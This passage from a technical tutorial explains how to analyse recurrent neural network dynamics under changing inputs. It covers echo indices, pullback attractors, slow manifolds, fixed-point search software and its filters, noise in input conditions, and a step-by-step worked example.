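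The network can still hold either of two memories when the input alternates between +0.6 and −0.6. If the state is 0.877 and the input is +0.6, the next state is tanh(1.754 + 0.6) = 0.982. The input −0.6 then gives tanh(1.964 − 0.6) = 0.877, and the cycle repeats. The slopes at the two steps are 0.071 and 0.460, so each full cycle multiplies a small displacement by 0.033, which makes the cycle strongly attracting. By symmetry, the cycle between −0.982 and −0.877 is equally stable. An unstable cycle that alternates between −0.199 and 0.199 separates the two. The boundary between the memories therefore moves at every step. It is at −0.199 just before an input of +0.6 and at 0.199 just before an input of −0.6.

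The memory survives because an input of −0.6 would have to last twelve steps to change the unit's sign, as in the first section. When the input alternates, each +0.6 undoes the small loss from the step before.

Lengthening the blocks of constant input moves the unit from one case to the other. The table shows the result of iterating the unit with alternating blocks of k steps at +0.6 and k steps at −0.6, starting with +0.6. The last column shows the response that a state near the upper attractor settles into.

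| Steps per block, k | Stable responses | Range of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.21 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 2 | −0.18 to 0.99 |
| 13 | 2 | −0.75 to 0.99 |
| 14 | 1 | −0.97 to 0.97 |

When each input is held for up to 11 steps, the unit keeps its sign. At 12 and 13 steps, the state crosses zero but the two responses are still distinct, so the unit retains its history, though its sign at a given moment is no longer enough to identify that history. From 14 steps on, every starting state leads to the same response, and the unit ends each block near the attractor for the current input. The zero-input analysis gives the right number of memories for fast switching, and the frozen-input analysis describes long holds.

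### Comparing hold time with settling time

To decide which picture applies, the analyst can compare how long an input lasts with how long the network takes to settle under it. The eigenvalues at the attractor may give a badly misleading settling time. Under the input −0.6, for example, the eigenvalue at the attractor −0.989 is 0.046, which corresponds to a relaxation time of about a third of a step. But this figure applies only near the attractor, and the unit takes twelve steps just to reach the attractor's side of zero. Nearly all of the delay comes from the ghost of the other attractor, which does not appear in a list of fixed points.

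For this unit, the standard estimate for slow motion near a fold is

π / √(0.71 (|u| − 0.533))

steps. At an input of 0.6 it gives about 14, close to the twelve steps observed. At 0.55 it gives about 28, so an input only just strong enough to remove an attractor has to last much longer before its removal matters. In a larger network, the analyst can measure the settling time directly by switching from one input to another and recording how many steps the state takes to arrive. The starting states should include those that the network occupies when the switch occurs.

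Zero input works for the fast alternation because zero is the average of +0.6 and −0.6. If the input instead alternates between 0 and 1.2 at every step, the average is 0.6, and a state that starts at the lower zero-input attractor, −0.958, moves to the positive side and stays there. The unit now has one response, as a constant input of 0.6 would predict, even though zero is one of the two inputs it receives.

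As before, the average is reliable only when the input varies little around it. An input that alternates between 0 and 1 averages 0.5. At a constant input of 0.5 the unit still has two attractors, but under the alternating input a state that starts at −0.958 again ends up positive.

### Responses in place of attractors

When the input is not periodic, there may be no finite pattern whose composed map the analyst could study, but one can still ask how many stable responses the network has to it. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) make this question precise in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*. They fix one input sequence that extends endlessly into the past and the future. An entire solution is a sequence of states, also endless in both directions, that obeys the network's update at every step. A fixed point is an entire solution for a constant input,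 and the cycle between 0.982 and 0.877 is one for the alternating input. For irregular input, an entire solution moves irregularly.

One way to look for such solutions is to start the network from every possible state at some past time, run it forward under the given inputs, and record the states it can occupy now. Starting further back usually leaves fewer states, because the influence of the starting state fades. The states that remain no matter how early the network starts make up the pullback attractor at the present time. If only one state remains at every moment, the network has the echo state property, meaning that its state depends only on the inputs. Researchers have traditionally treated this property as a requirement for reliable computation.

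Ceni and colleagues use an example from earlier work to show that the pullback attractor can be misleading about the future. Its update is

x(t+1) = tanh(u(t) x(t) / (1 + |x(t)|)),

where u is 1/1.5 before time zero and 1.5 from then on. Up to time zero every state shrinks toward 0, so the only entire solution is x = 0, and the network has the echo state property. After time zero, the state 0 repels, and every other state goes to one of two values, about 0.41 and −0.41. The definition looks from the past to the present and doesn't register this later split.

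They therefore count only responses that attract their surroundings at a uniform rate, meaning that the time nearby states need to come close does not depend on when they start. The echo index is the number of such responses, provided that together they attract all starting states except a set of zero volume, such as the boundaries between their basins, and that they stay at least some fixed distance apart. For the single unit with alternating input, the echo index is 2 for blocks of up to 13 steps and 1 for longer blocks.

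The echo index is undefined if some states approach anything other than such a response, for example a chaotic set or a continuum. An exact line or ring attractor therefore has no echo index. The index suits networks such as flip-flops, which store a few separate items, better than networks that store a continuous value.

The echo index also describes behavior over infinite time. Suppose the single unit receives +0.6 or −0.6 at random with equal probability. Eventually, twelve inputs in a row will have the sign opposite to the unit's and reverse it. The average wait for twelve inputs of −0.6 in a row is 2¹³ − 2 = 8,190 steps. The starting sign has no effect in the long run, but in a trial of 100 steps it almost always determines the final sign. Strictly, this sequence has no echo index either, because it contains arbitrarily long stretches of alternating inputs in which both signs survive,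 so the responses do not converge at a uniform rate. For a task with short trials, the number of responses over the length of a trial is more useful.

### Weak and strong inputs

Ceni and colleagues use the same idea to prove results for both extremes of input strength. If a convex region of states maps into itself under every allowed input, and each of these maps shrinks distances inside the region by at least some common factor, then any sequence of those inputs has exactly one response in the region. This is because two states that start there get closer at every step, whatever order the inputs arrive in.

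For weak inputs, Ceni and colleagues start from a constant input u₀ under which the network has n attracting fixed points. Each fixed point must have a small ball around it in which one step brings every state closer to the fixed point by a fixed proportion. If the real inputs stay close enough to u₀, each ball still maps into itself, so the network has at least n stable responses. This result formally justifies analysing a network at zero input when its real inputs are small. Requiring distances to shrink at every step is stricter than requiring stability, as the two matrices above illustrate, but Ceni and colleagues expect the result to hold for ordinary stable hyperbolic fixed points too.

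If no input to the single unit exceeds 0.5 in size, every state above 0.707 moves to a state above 0.723, where the slope is at most 0.954. The region from 0.707 to 1 therefore contains exactly one response to any such input sequence, and the region from −1 to −0.707 contains another. The same argument works for any limit below 0.533.

Strong inputs push units into the range where the slope of tanh is close to zero. If this happens to every unit at every step, all states converge and the echo index is 1, whatever the recurrent weights are. For the single unit, an input larger than about 2.88 in size is enough, because it keeps 2h + u outside the steep part of tanh for every h between −1 and 1. Between 0.533 and 2.88, neither guarantee applies. With an input that changes sign at every step, the two responses persist until its amplitude reaches about 2.30, more than four times the limit for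 a constant input.

In a network with several units, a large input may not reach every unit, so the result excludes inputs nearly perpendicular to some unit's input weights. In the two-unit flip-flop described earlier, a pulse on the first channel gives the second unit no input, so even a very large pulse leaves the second bit unchanged.

Ceni and colleagues illustrate the transition from two responses to one with the unit

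h(t) = tanh(1.01h(t−1) + w u(t)),

where u(t) is random between −1 and 1 and w sets its strength. At zero input, the unit has attractors at about 0.17 and −0.17, and a constant input of about 0.0007 removes one of them. With w = 0.0006, ten starting states settled into two responses. With w = 0.01, they converged on a single response that switched irregularly between the neighbourhoods of the two former attractors. With w = 0.05, the single response wandered around zero without distinct switches.

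The second result depends on the input's timing as well as its strength. If the input alternated regularly between +0.01 and −0.01 instead of varying at random, the unit would keep two responses. By the same calculation as for the first unit, both persist until the amplitude reaches about 0.20, roughly 300 times the limit for a constant input. The random input erases the memory because it sometimes pushes in one direction for many steps, and the unit's relaxation time, about 50 steps at the zero-input attractors, is long enough for those pushes to add up.

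Whether an echo index is robust depends on which changes to the input count as small. Suppose two sequences count as close whenever they agree for a long time around the present. Then, if every unit receives some input, every bounded sequence has others arbitrarily close to it with an echo index of 1. Adding very strong inputs far in the past and future produces such a sequence, because these inputs force all states together. Ceni and colleagues recommend limiting the change at every step instead, which suits a network that receives a little noise throughout.

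### A trained network with two responses

They also trained a network of 500 units on a context-dependent task. Two inputs carry signals that vary smoothly over about 50 steps. Two others carry brief pulses that switch the context on or off, each with a probability of 1% per step. One output has to hold the current context and feeds back into the network. The other has to copy the first signal when the context is on and the second when it is off.

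After training, Ceni and colleagues switched off the pulses, kept the two signals running, and started the network from 100 random states. From each state, the network converged to one of two moving responses, one for each context. Its state moved in a complicated way within each response, but the starting point affected only which response it converged to. A network can therefore perform reliably without the echo state property, and this task requires it to have more than one response.

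This network has no steady input indicating the context, unlike the decision network of Mante and colleagues. The context is stored only in the network's state, so both responses can occur under the same input. To reproduce the test in another network, the analyst has to give every copy of it the same input sequence and vary only the starting state. If each copy received its own random signals, their states would remain different even if the network had no memory.

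The simulation suggests an echo index of 2 but does not prove it. If a third response attracted 1% of the state space, 100 random starts would all miss it with a probability of about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). A short simulation could also mistake a trajectory along the boundary between two responses for a further response, although states that close to the boundary are rare. In a smaller, two-unit example, Ceni and colleagues started the network very close to such a boundary. Two states that differed by 10⁻¹¹ moved together for about 230 steps before they separated toward different responses.

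### Runs of repeated inputs

For inputs from a finite set, Ashwin and Ceni relate the echo index to the number of times each symbol repeats. They assume that each symbol's map has finitely many stable hyperbolic fixed points, whose basins fill the state space except for a set of zero volume. They also assume that no attractor of one map lies on a basin boundary of another.

Under these assumptions, every attractor of one map lies in the basin of exactly one attractor of each other map. These transitions can be listed in a table, much like an automaton's transition table. If the network rests at an attractor of f_a and the input changes to b, the table gives the attractor of f_b that the network approaches next. A sequence of symbols may permit several itineraries, depending on the starting attractor.

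Ashwin and Ceni prove that there is a minimum run length above which every itinerary corresponds to a stable response. If each symbol always repeats at least that many times in a row, the state has time to come close to each attractor before the symbol changes. The echo index is then at least the number of distinct itineraries that extend back through the whole past. If one symbol has a single attractor that draws in all states within a common time, each long run of that symbol brings all itineraries together, and the echo index is exactly 1.

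In general, the itineraries give only a lower bound on the number of stable responses. Each of the two maps that Ashwin and Ceni construct has one attractor, but alternating them produces infinitely many stable responses. The first map applies a function f and then adds 1, and the second subtracts 1 and then applies f. When they alternate, the shifts cancel and each pair of steps applies f twice, so each attracting fixed point of f gives a stable response. When one map repeats, its shifts add up and carry the state past these points to a single attractor. The single tanh unit is a milder case, with one itinerary but two responses when its input alternates.

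The maximum run length also matters, as their two-unit example shows. The second unit has a feedback weight of 7/4 and stores one bit. Symbols 0 and 1 give it inputs of 0.05 and −0.5. Under constant 0 the network has two attractors, and under constant 1 it has only the lower one. The critical input for this feedback weight is about 0.36 in magnitude, so symbol 1 removes the upper attractor but leaves a slow point in its place. The units are also leaky, replacing only a quarter of their activity per step, which slows them further, so it takes about 30 repetitions of symbol 1 to bring every upper state down to the lower side.

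Ashwin and Ceni simulated this network from 50 starting states, using random input sequences with different limits on how long each symbol could repeat. When runs of symbol 1 could exceed 30 steps and the simulation lasted long enough, all starting states converged to one response. When runs of symbol 1 were short and each run of symbol 0 was long, they converged to two. But when runs of symbol 0 could also be short, they sometimes converged to one response even though no run of symbol 1 reached 30 steps, probably because the state did not recover fully between those runs and their effects accumulated. It is therefore not enough to check whether the longest run of an input could erase a memory on its own.

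The count also depended on the length of the simulation. After 100 steps, the states often formed more groups than the network has long-run responses. After 1,000 steps, most counts had fallen to one or two, but some sequences that permitted long runs had not yet contained a long run and still appeared to have two responses. After 2,000 steps, a fairly clear boundary separated the two cases.

### Limits in large networks

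These results are hard to apply to a trained network with hundreds of units. The theorem on run lengths guarantees that a minimum exists but doesn't give its value. To calculate it, the analyst would need to know every attractor, its basin, and the time states take to cross from one basin to another. A fixed-point search can locate the attractors but does not map their basins. Mapping them with a grid of starting states works for two units but is impossible for 500.

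The contraction argument does not rely on basins of attraction, but it requires a bound on the recurrent Jacobian throughout a region and for every allowed input. The bound must hold in a measure of distance, so bounding the eigenvalues at a fixed point is not enough. Many networks would fail a simple version of this test but still have well-separated responses, as the single unit does when its input alternates between +0.6 and −0.6.

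The number of composed maps grows quickly with the length of the input pattern. Two symbols form 1,024 patterns of ten steps, and the Yelp vocabulary of 90,000 words forms about 8 billion pairs. An analyst can examine only a small selection, such as the most frequent patterns in the data. Ashwin and Ceni note that the echo index may depend on subtler features of the sequence than run lengths, and that maps with periodic or chaotic attractors are even harder to analyze. A single periodic attractor of one map can have points in several basins of the next, in which case the response depends on exactly when the input changes.

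## Checking that the network visits what was analysed

A fixed-point search can return exact solutions of h = F(h, x) that have no bearing on the running network. This can happen in three ways.

The network may never receive the input that is held constant for the analysis. Comparing that input with the recorded inputs will show whether this is so, but only if all channels are compared together. For example, a stimulus and a go signal may both occur in every trial but never at the same time, so an input that combines them would look normal if each channel were checked separately. Similarly, the average of many word vectors usually doesn't match the vector for any word.

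The network may receive an input too briefly for its state to settle at the corresponding fixed point. Smith and colleagues trained their three-bit memory on inputs in which each channel was equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1 at every step. All three channels are therefore zero on only one step in 27, and two such steps in a row are rarer still. The fixed points at zero input can serve as expansion points for this network, but they do not show where its state settles.

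Finally, the fixed point may lie far from every visited state, even when the input is realistic and lasts long enough. This happens with the spare fixed point of the sine-wave generator at its slowest frequencies, and with the ring that MemoryPro networks do not use during the context period.

### What a search from visited states finds

Starting the search from visited states makes distant results less likely, because an optimiser usually stops at a minimum of q near its starting point. But the optimiser doesn't follow the network's own motion. The network moves from h to F(h, x), whereas gradient descent on q moves h in the direction

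−(I − J_rec)ᵀ (h − F(h, x)).

Running the network and minimising q by gradient descent can lead to different places from the same starting state. At zero input, the single unit h(t) = tanh(2h(t−1)) goes from 0.4 to 0.66, then to 0.87, and on to its attractor at 0.958. Gradient descent from 0.4 instead moves down to the unstable fixed point at 0. The same happens from every start between 0 and 0.44, because q has a local maximum at 0.44. This behaviour lets the search find saddles, but it can also return a point in a region the network never visits from that start.

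Adding noise to the starting states, as Aitken and colleagues did, widens the search. But it also makes irrelevant results more likely, because the noise usually points in directions in which the state hardly varies during the task.

### When an unvisited point matters

A fixed point can matter even if the network never visits it. Examples are the saddles between the flip-flop's memories and the points at the centre of the sine-wave generator's oscillations. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* also mentions fixed points that are waypoints along non-fixed attractors.

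Whether the linear approximation around a point applies to the visited states depends on more than distance. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term of the Taylor expansion to be larger than both the constant and the quadratic term. Along a single direction, write the velocity at a displacement δ from the point as

c + aδ + ½bδ².

The linear term is then the largest when

|c/a| < |δ| < |2a/b|.

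At a true fixed point c is zero, so the range begins at the point itself. At a slow point with c = 0.001, a = −0.05 and b = 0.1, the range runs from 0.02 to 1. Below 0.02 the drift dominates, and above 1 the curvature does. A distant point can therefore be a good expansion point if the curvature b is small.

If the visited states fall outside the range where the linear approximation around a fixed point holds, the point's eigenvalues reveal little about the dynamics at those states, though a saddle may still mark a boundary. The analyst can test this by starting the network on either side of the proposed boundary. If the point is the proposed centre of an oscillation, the analyst can check whether its eigenvalues predict the right frequency. If a distant point can't be used to predict anything correctly about the visited states, there is no reason to treat it as part of the mechanism.

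### Distance to the recorded states

A simple measure of visitation is the distance from the fixed point to the nearest recorded state, divided by the spread of the recorded states:

d(h*) = min_t ‖h(t) − h*‖ / s, with s² = mean_t ‖h(t) − h̄‖².

Here h̄ is the average recorded state, and t includes only the steps when the network received the held input x*. Including states from other periods would make a point look visited even if the network reaches it only under a different input.

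No single threshold for d suits every network, because in a noisy network with hundreds of units, even two visited states are rarely close together. To get a reference range, the analyst can split the trials in half and compute d for each state in one half relative to the states in the other. A fixed point whose d is within this range is as close to the recorded states as they are to each other.

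It also helps to compute d separately for each response of the network. In the earlier example of a single unit whose input alternates between +0.6 and −0.6, the only attractor under −0.6 alone is at −0.989. If the unit stores a positive sign, its state alternates between 0.982 and 0.877, and the attractor is about 36 spreads away. Pooling these trials with negative-sign trials makes the nearest recorded state −0.982, so the attractor looks thoroughly visited even though a unit storing a positive sign never approaches it.

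### Testing the linear prediction

The next check is whether the linear system predicts the network's motion. Start it at a recorded state h(t), give it the real inputs for k steps, and call the result ĥ(t+k). The error relative to the distance that the network moves is

E_k = ‖ĥ(t+k) − h(t+k)‖ / ‖h(t+k) − h(t)‖.

A value of 0 means the prediction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than predicting no movement. Over many trials, it is safer to sum the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, since a state that barely moves would otherwise dominate the average.

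Smith and colleagues divide the error by the length of the state vector instead. The single unit shows how much the choice of divisor matters. It starts at −0.958 and receives a constant input of 0.6, while the linear system is linearised around −0.958 and zero input.

| Steps | Network | Linear system | Error / length of state | Error / distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.866 | −0.908 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
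| 5 | −0.703 | −0.898 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0.988 | −0.898 | 1.91 | 0.97 |

After one step, the linear system's error is only 5% of the state's length, but that is almost half of the distance the state moved. After 15 steps, the network's state has changed sign and the linear system's has not. Repeating a one-step test from true states shows whether the approximation is accurate locally. To support a claim about memory or the final choice, the number of steps, k, has to cover the time the memory lasts or the choice takes.

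### Jacobians along real trajectories

The analyst can also dispense with fixed points and compute the Jacobians at the pairs of state and input that occur in a trial. Let J_k be the recurrent Jacobian at (h(k−1), x(k)) and B_t the input Jacobian at (h(t−1), x(t)). A small change in the input at step t then changes an output with weights w at the final step T by

w · J_T J_(T−1) ⋯ J_(t+1) B_t

per unit of change in the input. The analysis around a fixed point replaces this product with w · J_recᵀ⁻ᵗ J_inp, where the exponent is the number of remaining steps, T − t, and all the matrices come from one expansion point. If the two expressions agree for most steps of most trials, the fixed point describes how the network processes its real inputs. Standard software for training networks can compute the first expression for all t in a single backward pass.

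This comparison covers effects that depend on the displaced state, such as the excursions after modifier words in a sentiment classifier, and gates that open and close with each input. As with composed maps, it has to use the whole product of the Jacobians, not their separate eigenvalues.

Sussillo and Barak point out that an expansion with a constant term is possible at any state, fixed or not. But away from slow points the constant term is large, so the state soon leaves the region where the expansion is accurate. Jacobians along a trajectory can show how the network responds to small changes in one trial, but they do not by themselves map attractors and boundaries.

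### Inputs and outliers in the software

FixedPointFinder, a toolbox by Golub and Sussillo, requires the user to supply the starting states and the input to hold constant. The input can be a single vector for all the starting states or a separate vector for each. With separate vectors, the user can pair each visited state with the input the network received at that moment, which prevents a search from combining a state from one task period with an input from another. The toolbox does not check whether the network ever receives the input the user supplies.

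canns, a package with its own FixedPointFinder class, draws 1,024 starting states by default and accepts a mask that marks which time steps to draw from. The mask can exclude padding or restrict the search to one task period. When it removes duplicates, canns compares inputs as well as states, so the same state under two different inputs counts as two fixed points.

Both canns and rnntoolkit, another package with such a class, discard distant results by default. The code of rnntoolkit first computes the centroid c of the starting states h_i and then keeps a fixed point only if

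‖h* − c‖ / mean_i ‖h_i − c‖ < 10.

This filter removes only gross outliers, since a point nine times as far out as the average starting state still passes. It can also keep points that lie in gaps between the states. If the starting states form a ring, a point at its centre passes because it is at distance zero from the centroid, even though no state comes near it. So the filter cannot replace measuring the distance to the nearest recorded state.

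The optimiser in rnntoolkit also appears to overwrite the starting states if they are already in the right format and on the same device as the network. The centroid would then be computed from the search results instead of the visited states. Keeping a separate copy of the visited states and using it to compute the distances avoids this problem.

Reverse Engineering Neural Networks uses a different filter, which drops fixed points that have no others nearby. This would remove an isolated saddle but keep a dense cluster of fixed points far from every trajectory. With any of these filters, it helps to list the rejected points and test whether the network uses any saddles among them.

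### Learned expansion points

Even with good fixed points, the analyst must decide which one to use for a given state. The usual choice is the nearest, but the nearest point may lie across a boundary. Smith and colleagues trained a second network to make the choice. Their model, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, has its own state a and follows

a(t) = e + J_rec (a(t−1) − e) + J_inp (x(t) − x*),

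where e = E(a(t−1)) is the expansion point and both Jacobians come from the original network at (e, x*). The function E is a small network with two layers.

They train E and the recurrent network together and minimise four quantities: the task error of the recurrent network, the task error of the linear system, the distance between their states, and the sum of ‖e − F(e, x*)‖² over all steps. The last term pushes the expansion points towards fixed points, and it had by far the largest weight in their experiments. It is also necessary because the model's equation leaves out the drift F(e, x*) − e and so assumes that every expansion point is exactly fixed.

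Smith and colleagues set the held input x* in advance by the rule described earlier, so training does not choose it. E receives only the state, so the context can influence E's output only once it has affected the state. Smith and colleagues suggest also giving E the input but did not test this.

Smith and colleagues ran the linear system through entire held-out trials. Its error was lower than the standard method's error over single steps, even though errors normally accumulate over a trial. But the standard method was applied to a different network, one trained in the ordinary way. In the three-bit task, training with the linear system changed the solution. The gated network had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, instead of strongly attracting points with saddles between them. Smith and colleagues got the same change when they started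 from the weights of an ordinary trained network.

For an existing network, the method can therefore replace the mechanism the analyst wanted to study. The analyst can check for this by comparing the network's fixed points before and after the joint training. In the context-dependent task, they changed little. The method is more useful for training a new network that linear systems describe well.

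### Memories on slow manifolds

A fixed-point search with the right input can find a network's only attractor and still miss the states that hold the memory. Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, trained 1,524 networks to remember a stimulus over a delay and compare it with a second one. They stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network keep running without input.

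| Where the state went | Networks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It stayed at a fixed point that stored the memory | 703 | 46% |
| It moved to a fixed point unrelated to the stimulus | 534 | 35% |
| It approached a limit cycle | 182 | 12% |
| It approached a fixed point or a limit cycle, depending on the stimulus | 105 | 7% |

In the 534 networks, the state moves slowly towards the fixed point along a surface called a slow manifold. The state's position on this surface encodes the memory, which disappears once the state reaches the fixed point. The delay has no input, so a search at zero input uses the correct condition. But an analyst who found only one attractor might conclude that the network cannot remember anything.

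The attractor helps explain the memory even though the network does not visit it. In an example network, the linearization around the attractor has many eigenvalues near the imaginary axis, which in continuous time can indicate slow decay. The corresponding modes describe the directions in which the state drifts, provided that the linear approximation holds for the states the network visits during the delay.

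Longer delays distinguished the mechanisms. Networks that stored memories at fixed points were unaffected by a delay five times as long as in training. Networks with slow manifolds tolerated roughly a doubling of the delay and then gradually lost the memory. But the slow-manifold networks were more robust to noise added to the first stimulus. In networks with several attractors, this noise could push the state into the wrong basin, where it stayed.

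The shares don't estimate how common each mechanism is in general, because Ghazizadeh and Ching deliberately varied the initial weights, and strong output feedback favoured memories at fixed points. Their training method also encouraged a stable readout of the memory during the delay, which both mechanisms can provide. The result does show that a single task can produce either mechanism, so the analyst has to run the network past the end of the delay to find out which one it uses.

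### Noise as part of the input condition

If a network learned its task with noise, holding the input at its usual value and removing the noise creates a condition that never occurred in training. As described earlier, Eckstein and Srinivasan found that this moves the fixed points and that the shift predicts the resulting errors. The size of the effect on a rectifier depends on its mean input μ. With noise of standard deviation σ, the average output is

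μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, the rise of 0.04 at the threshold falls to 0.008 at μ = 0.1 or −0.1 and to less than 0.001 at 0.2 or −0.2.

A small shift per unit can move the fixed point a long way. If noise changes the average next state by a vector b, the fixed point moves by approximately

(I − J_rec)⁻¹ b,

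as for a small constant input. Slow modes amplify b the most, so slow memories are especially sensitive.

To include the noise, Eckstein and Srinivasan replaced the activation function in the speed function with its average over 300 random samples. They started each search from the final state of a noise-free trial with the same input. This method doesn't account for the state's own fluctuations, so it is useful to check the result against the average state in a noisy simulation.

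Where the noise enters also matters. They trained other networks with noise added after the activation function, and these performed best without noise. Such noise averages to zero in a single step, so averaging the update would predict no shift. The state can still shift if displacements decay faster on one side of the fixed point than on the other, because it then spends more time on the slower side. Their experiments with a single neuron suggest that training keeps networks away from this asymmetry when the noise comes after the activation function, but moves them towards the threshold when it comes before.

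The same effect appeared in a more complex task, in which a network of 672 units steered a particle through a maze. The network performed best at the noise level used in training, and without noise the particle stopped short of its destination. A complete input condition therefore specifies the held input, the size of the noise and where the noise enters.

### Choosing input conditions step by step

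Consider an invented task. A network receives a context signal, A or B, throughout each trial. A cue with one of four values appears for 60 steps, followed by a delay of 100 steps. Then a stream of numbers changes every 2 steps for 80 steps. Finally, a go signal lasts 30 steps, during which the network reports whether the stream's average was above the cue (in context A) or below it (in context B). The network learned the task with noise of standard deviation 0.1 inside its activation function. Suppose the analyst measures these relaxation times:

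| Period | Each input lasts (steps) | Relaxation time (steps) | Displacement left when the input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 60 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Delay | 100 | 500 for the stored cue, below 8 for other modes | 82% of the stored cue |
| Stream | 2 | 25 for the response to a new number | 92% |
| Go | 30 | 60 | 61% |

1. List the combinations of inputs that occur and how long each lasts. The context signal is always on, so the analyst can rule out zero input on all channels.
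2. Measure how fast the network settles under each combination, starting from the states in which that input arrives, and compare this with how long the input lasts.
3. Choose the input conditions. In the cue period, hold each of the eight combinations of context and cue, because the state has time to settle. In the delay, hold the context alone and accept slow points. In the stream, the state covers only 8% of the distance to a new fixed point before the number changes, so hold the context and set the stream to its average. In the go period, hold the context and the go signal, but take the answer from simulations that start at the end of the stream, because the state is still far from settled when the trial ends. This makes 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14 frozen-input systems.
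4. Search each system from states recorded in the matching period, with the update averaged over the training noise.
5. Compute the distance from each result to the recorded states. Suppose the search in the delay finds a curve of slow points 0.1 spreads away and one attractor 5 spreads away. Run the network for 5,000 steps from the end of the delay, with only the context and the noise on. If it ends up around the attractor whatever the cue was, the memory lies on the curve, and the attractor describes the network only after it has forgotten the cue.
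6. Test the linear prediction over the time for which it has to hold. This is 100 steps for the delay, but 80 for the stream, because the network must remember the cue until the stream ends.
7. Compute the Jacobians along real trials. Suppose the stored cue has a relaxation time of 500 steps at the average stream value, which would leave 85% of it after 80 steps. If the product of the real Jacobians leaves only 51%, its effective relaxation time is about 120 steps. The average input then overstates the memory, and the analyst should use the Jacobians along the trials for this period instead.
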